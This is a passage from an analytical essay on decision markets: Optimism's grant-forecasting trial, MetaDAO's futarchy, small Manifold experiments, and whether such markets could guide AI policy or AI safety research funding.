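| Rocket Pool | $59.0 million | 2 | Market |
| SuperForm | $48.0 million | 3 | Market |
| Balancer & Beets | $47.0 million | 6 | Market |
| Avantis | $44.0 million | Below 10 | Market |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | Below 10 | Market |
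| Silo | $41.2 million | 8 | Council |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 1 | Council |
| Reservoir | $38.8 million | 5 | Council |
| Sushiswap | $37.7 million | Below 10 | Nobody |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 4 | Council |

The forecasts for the market's five winners add up to $239 million in growth. According to a reply from the grants council's side, the winners grew by about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the favourite, stayed at zero. People deposit its token in other projects, and there seems to have been some confusion about whether those deposits counted.

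The market did better at picking projects than at predicting their growth. Its five picks grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's top five, and they included the two projects that grew most. A random pick of five from the 22 projects would include both about one time in 23. But the market and the council shared two picks, so the comparison rests on three projects each. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind the project in fifth. The market also chose the worst performer among the projects either side selected.

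A council member objected in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* that Balancer & Beets had lost value when measured in ether, Ethereum's currency, and that most of the apparent growth came from rising prices. The member also complained that the council had no information about how projects would use their grants, which is what it normally judges. In reply to a similar complaint, Optimism said the council had been free to run its usual application process. Either way, the council lacked its usual information, so the market's better result here is weak evidence that a market would beat the council in an ordinary round.

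### Was play money to blame?

Traders in the Optimism trial used free play tokens, and the most successful received real OP at the end. They could win OP without risking their own money, which encourages long-shot bets. Free tokens also attracted cheats. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots and kept 430 forecasters, so about nine in ten sign-ups were probably fake.

Optimism suspects that play money inflated the forecasts, but it gives two other possible reasons. The 50 million play tokens used to start trading may have anchored the forecasts, and traders who wanted a particular project to get a grant could help it by raising its forecast. Real money would make raising a forecast more expensive but wouldn't remove the motive. Some overestimation is also normal when an organiser picks the highest of many uncertain forecasts, because those tend to be the ones that err upward. That can't explain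 much here, because the winners fell short of their forecasts by about $42 million each on average, while the top ten forecasts spanned only $22 million.

To measure the effect of play money, an organiser would need to run the same questions with both play and real money. The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, ran a real-money market in July 2025, but with different questions. Traders forecast the total value locked in four lending projects, and the project with the highest forecast would get $100,000 (Geer, 2025, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*). Morpho won (*Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1*, 2025). Even a perfect forecast for Morpho would be a single result, and it would not show what the money would have done for the other three projects.

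### Did the grants cause the growth?

Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* tried to estimate how much growth the grants caused by comparing projects just above and just below the market's cut-off. Polynomial, in fifth place, and Silo, in sixth, had almost identical forecasts, so it was close to chance which one got the market's grant. In the initial comparison, funded projects appeared to grow more. After the analysts adjusted for each project's growth before the grants, the difference was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

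The analysis used 8,514 daily observations from only 22 projects, five with a grant from the market and 17 without. But five of those 17 received the same 100,000 OP from the council, including the projects that the market ranked sixth, seventh and eighth. Near the cut-off, the analysts were therefore largely comparing funded projects with other funded projects, which would hide any effect.

Those extra grants also make it unclear which projects met the condition. Traders forecast growth "if they receive 100K OP", which doesn't specify who would pay. Read literally, the condition held for ten projects, and Optimism could have scored the forecasts for all ten. If "receive" meant receiving the market's grant, the condition held for only five.

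### Organisations run by their token price

MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, has used decision markets far more often. It serves decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold crypto tokens and normally vote on how to spend a shared fund. MetaDAO replaces the vote with a comparison of the "pass" and "fail" prices described earlier. In an example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, a proposal to cut the rewards paid to token holders by 70% goes through if the average "pass" price is at least 3% higher than the average "fail" price.

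DAOs' use of decision markets has grown quickly. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 62 of these markets across nine DAOs between November 2023 and early 2025. The average trade since May 2024 was only about $219. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* found that trading on proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs by October 2026.

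These figures measure how much people use the markets, which is weak evidence that the markets lead to good decisions, since a badly run organisation can also have heavy trading. Rising token prices aren't much better evidence. Pine Analytics reports that tokens launched through MetaDAO gained about $41 million in value in a quarter when the overall crypto market fell by 25%. But it also describes great excitement about the launches, and investors may have been paying for the novelty. There appears to be no published test of whether proposals these markets approved did better than similar ones they rejected.

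The closest attempt is Weidener and Shilina's *Futarchy in decentralized science*, which looks at past votes in VitaDAO, a funder of biomedical research. They report that every decision they examined matched what futarchy would have chosen. However, they ran no markets. They estimated each proposal's value themselves, already knowing the result, and compared it with a cautious guess about what would have happened without the proposal. If a project raised $4 million and the alternative is assumed to be roughly nothing, approving it will always look right. They acknowledge that the exercise does not validate market-based decisions.

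A better test would compare proposals that barely passed with proposals that barely failed. Researchers have done this for ordinary DAO votes, where narrowly passing a proposal raised the token's return by an estimated 4.7%. The method needs a change for futarchy, because the token's price also determines the decision. Suppose traders price a token at $1.03 if a proposal passes and $1.00 if it fails. The ordinary token trades somewhere in between, then moves to about $1.03 after approval or $1.00 after rejection. A study of the next day's prices would find that approval was worth 3%, but it would only be measuring the traders' forecast again. Researchers would have to wait months and use something other than the immediate price, such as the organisation's revenue.

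### Two small experiments

One blogger created markets on the results of possible randomised self-experiments, then ran two of the experiments. The market on the Pomodoro method, which divides work into short timed sessions, got a logarithmic score of −0.326, and the market on vitamin D got −0.333. A constant forecast of 50% would score −0.69. Both scores are about what a forecaster would get by giving the right answer a 72% chance. Someone who gave 72% to a randomly chosen answer each time would still favour the right answer both times with a probability of one in four. The blogger calculated that the results were worth a little under one bit of evidence for futarchy, but called the calculation very bad statistical practice.

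The design is good, but the sample is small. In this kind of randomised experiment, the same person spends some days with the treatment and some without, so the result measures the treatment's effect directly. A market on that result forecasts the effect of an action, which the Iowa and Optimism markets did not do.

The second experiment was a game of rock-paper-scissors between Manifold's traders and a user called Tumbles. In each round, Tumbles secretly chose a move and then opened three markets on whether Manifold would win the best-of-seven series, one for each move Manifold could play. Manifold played the move whose market had the highest price, and the other two markets were void. Tumbles could also try to mislead the other traders by betting, except in the last 12 hours of a round. Manifold won 4–3.

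A player who picks moves at random wins a series like this half the time, so the result is almost no evidence about whether the prices helped. The seven decisive rounds aren't seven separate tests, because every market that counted was about who won the series. The contest does show that traders can run a decision market to the end against an opponent who is trying to beat them. The coin market on Manifold, by contrast, produced a price far from the coin's real odds.

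### The branch nobody sees

Suppose traders forecast that project X will grow by $10 million with a grant and project Y by $8 million. The organiser funds X, which grows by $10 million, as forecast. But Y might have grown by $20 million with the same money, in which case the organiser made the wrong choice. Traders could also overestimate every project's growth by $40 million and still rank the projects correctly.

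The score on the chosen branch is therefore not enough to show whether the choice was good. The Iowa market's forecast for Dole was reasonably accurate, which is some reason to trust the same traders' forecasts for Forbes, but they knew much more about Dole and traded contracts on the other candidates at tiny prices. Watching what happens to the rejected option doesn't help either. Optimism could see how Sushiswap grew without a grant, but that couldn't test the forecast of how it would grow with one.

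Even a thousand accurate forecasts for chosen projects wouldn't show whether traders consistently underestimate the projects they reject. To find out, an organiser has to choose some options for reasons unrelated to their forecasts. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* describes an experiment where this would be easy. In it, 113 people traded in 16 markets on how one man would rate different films, and he then watched five of them. If an organiser draws the five at random, the forecasts that can be scored are a fair sample of all 16, including those for films that traders expected him to hate, and a bad film would waste only an evening of his time.

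### What carries over to AI

The Iowa market is the closest of these cases to the running example. The condition was a political decision the market didn't control, the outcome was a number officials would publish, and the two were months apart. The Iowa market produced one scored forecast, Optimism produced five (ten on a generous count), and the self-experiments produced two. By the earlier calculation, detecting a ten-point error in forecasts like the AI example takes about 336 scored questions.

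MetaDAO's experience is harder to transfer to AI policy, even though it involves many more decisions. A token price responds at once to what traders expect in later years, so the organisation can act without waiting for an outcome. Share prices are a rough equivalent for AI policy. A market could forecast the share price of Nvidia, the chip maker, a week after Congress votes on a statute, both if the statute passes and if it fails. That market would settle quickly, but it would measure how investors expect the statute to affect one company's profits. It would not show whether computing power doubled in 2028, and it would provide even less evidence about whether the statute prevented accidents.

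Optimism's trial ran for only 84 days, and its outcome still moved with crypto prices that had little to do with the grants. Over two years, chip sales will respond to interest rates, wars, new chip designs and much else, so a single result will be weaker evidence of a statute's effect. A failure to predict growth over 12 weeks with play money doesn't prove that experts betting real money would fail at AI questions, but no track record yet justifies trusting them on longer-term questions.

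Grants for AI safety research would be a more practical place to build one. A funder with 200 applications could ask forecasters how likely each project is to meet a stated goal within a year if funded. It could then choose most grants as usual and award 20 more by lottery among the remaining applications that meet a minimum standard. The lottery grants would show how well the forecasters judge projects that the funder would otherwise have turned down. Twenty results would reveal only large errors, so the funder would have to repeat the exercise for several years. Skill at judging research projects also might not extend to judging laws.
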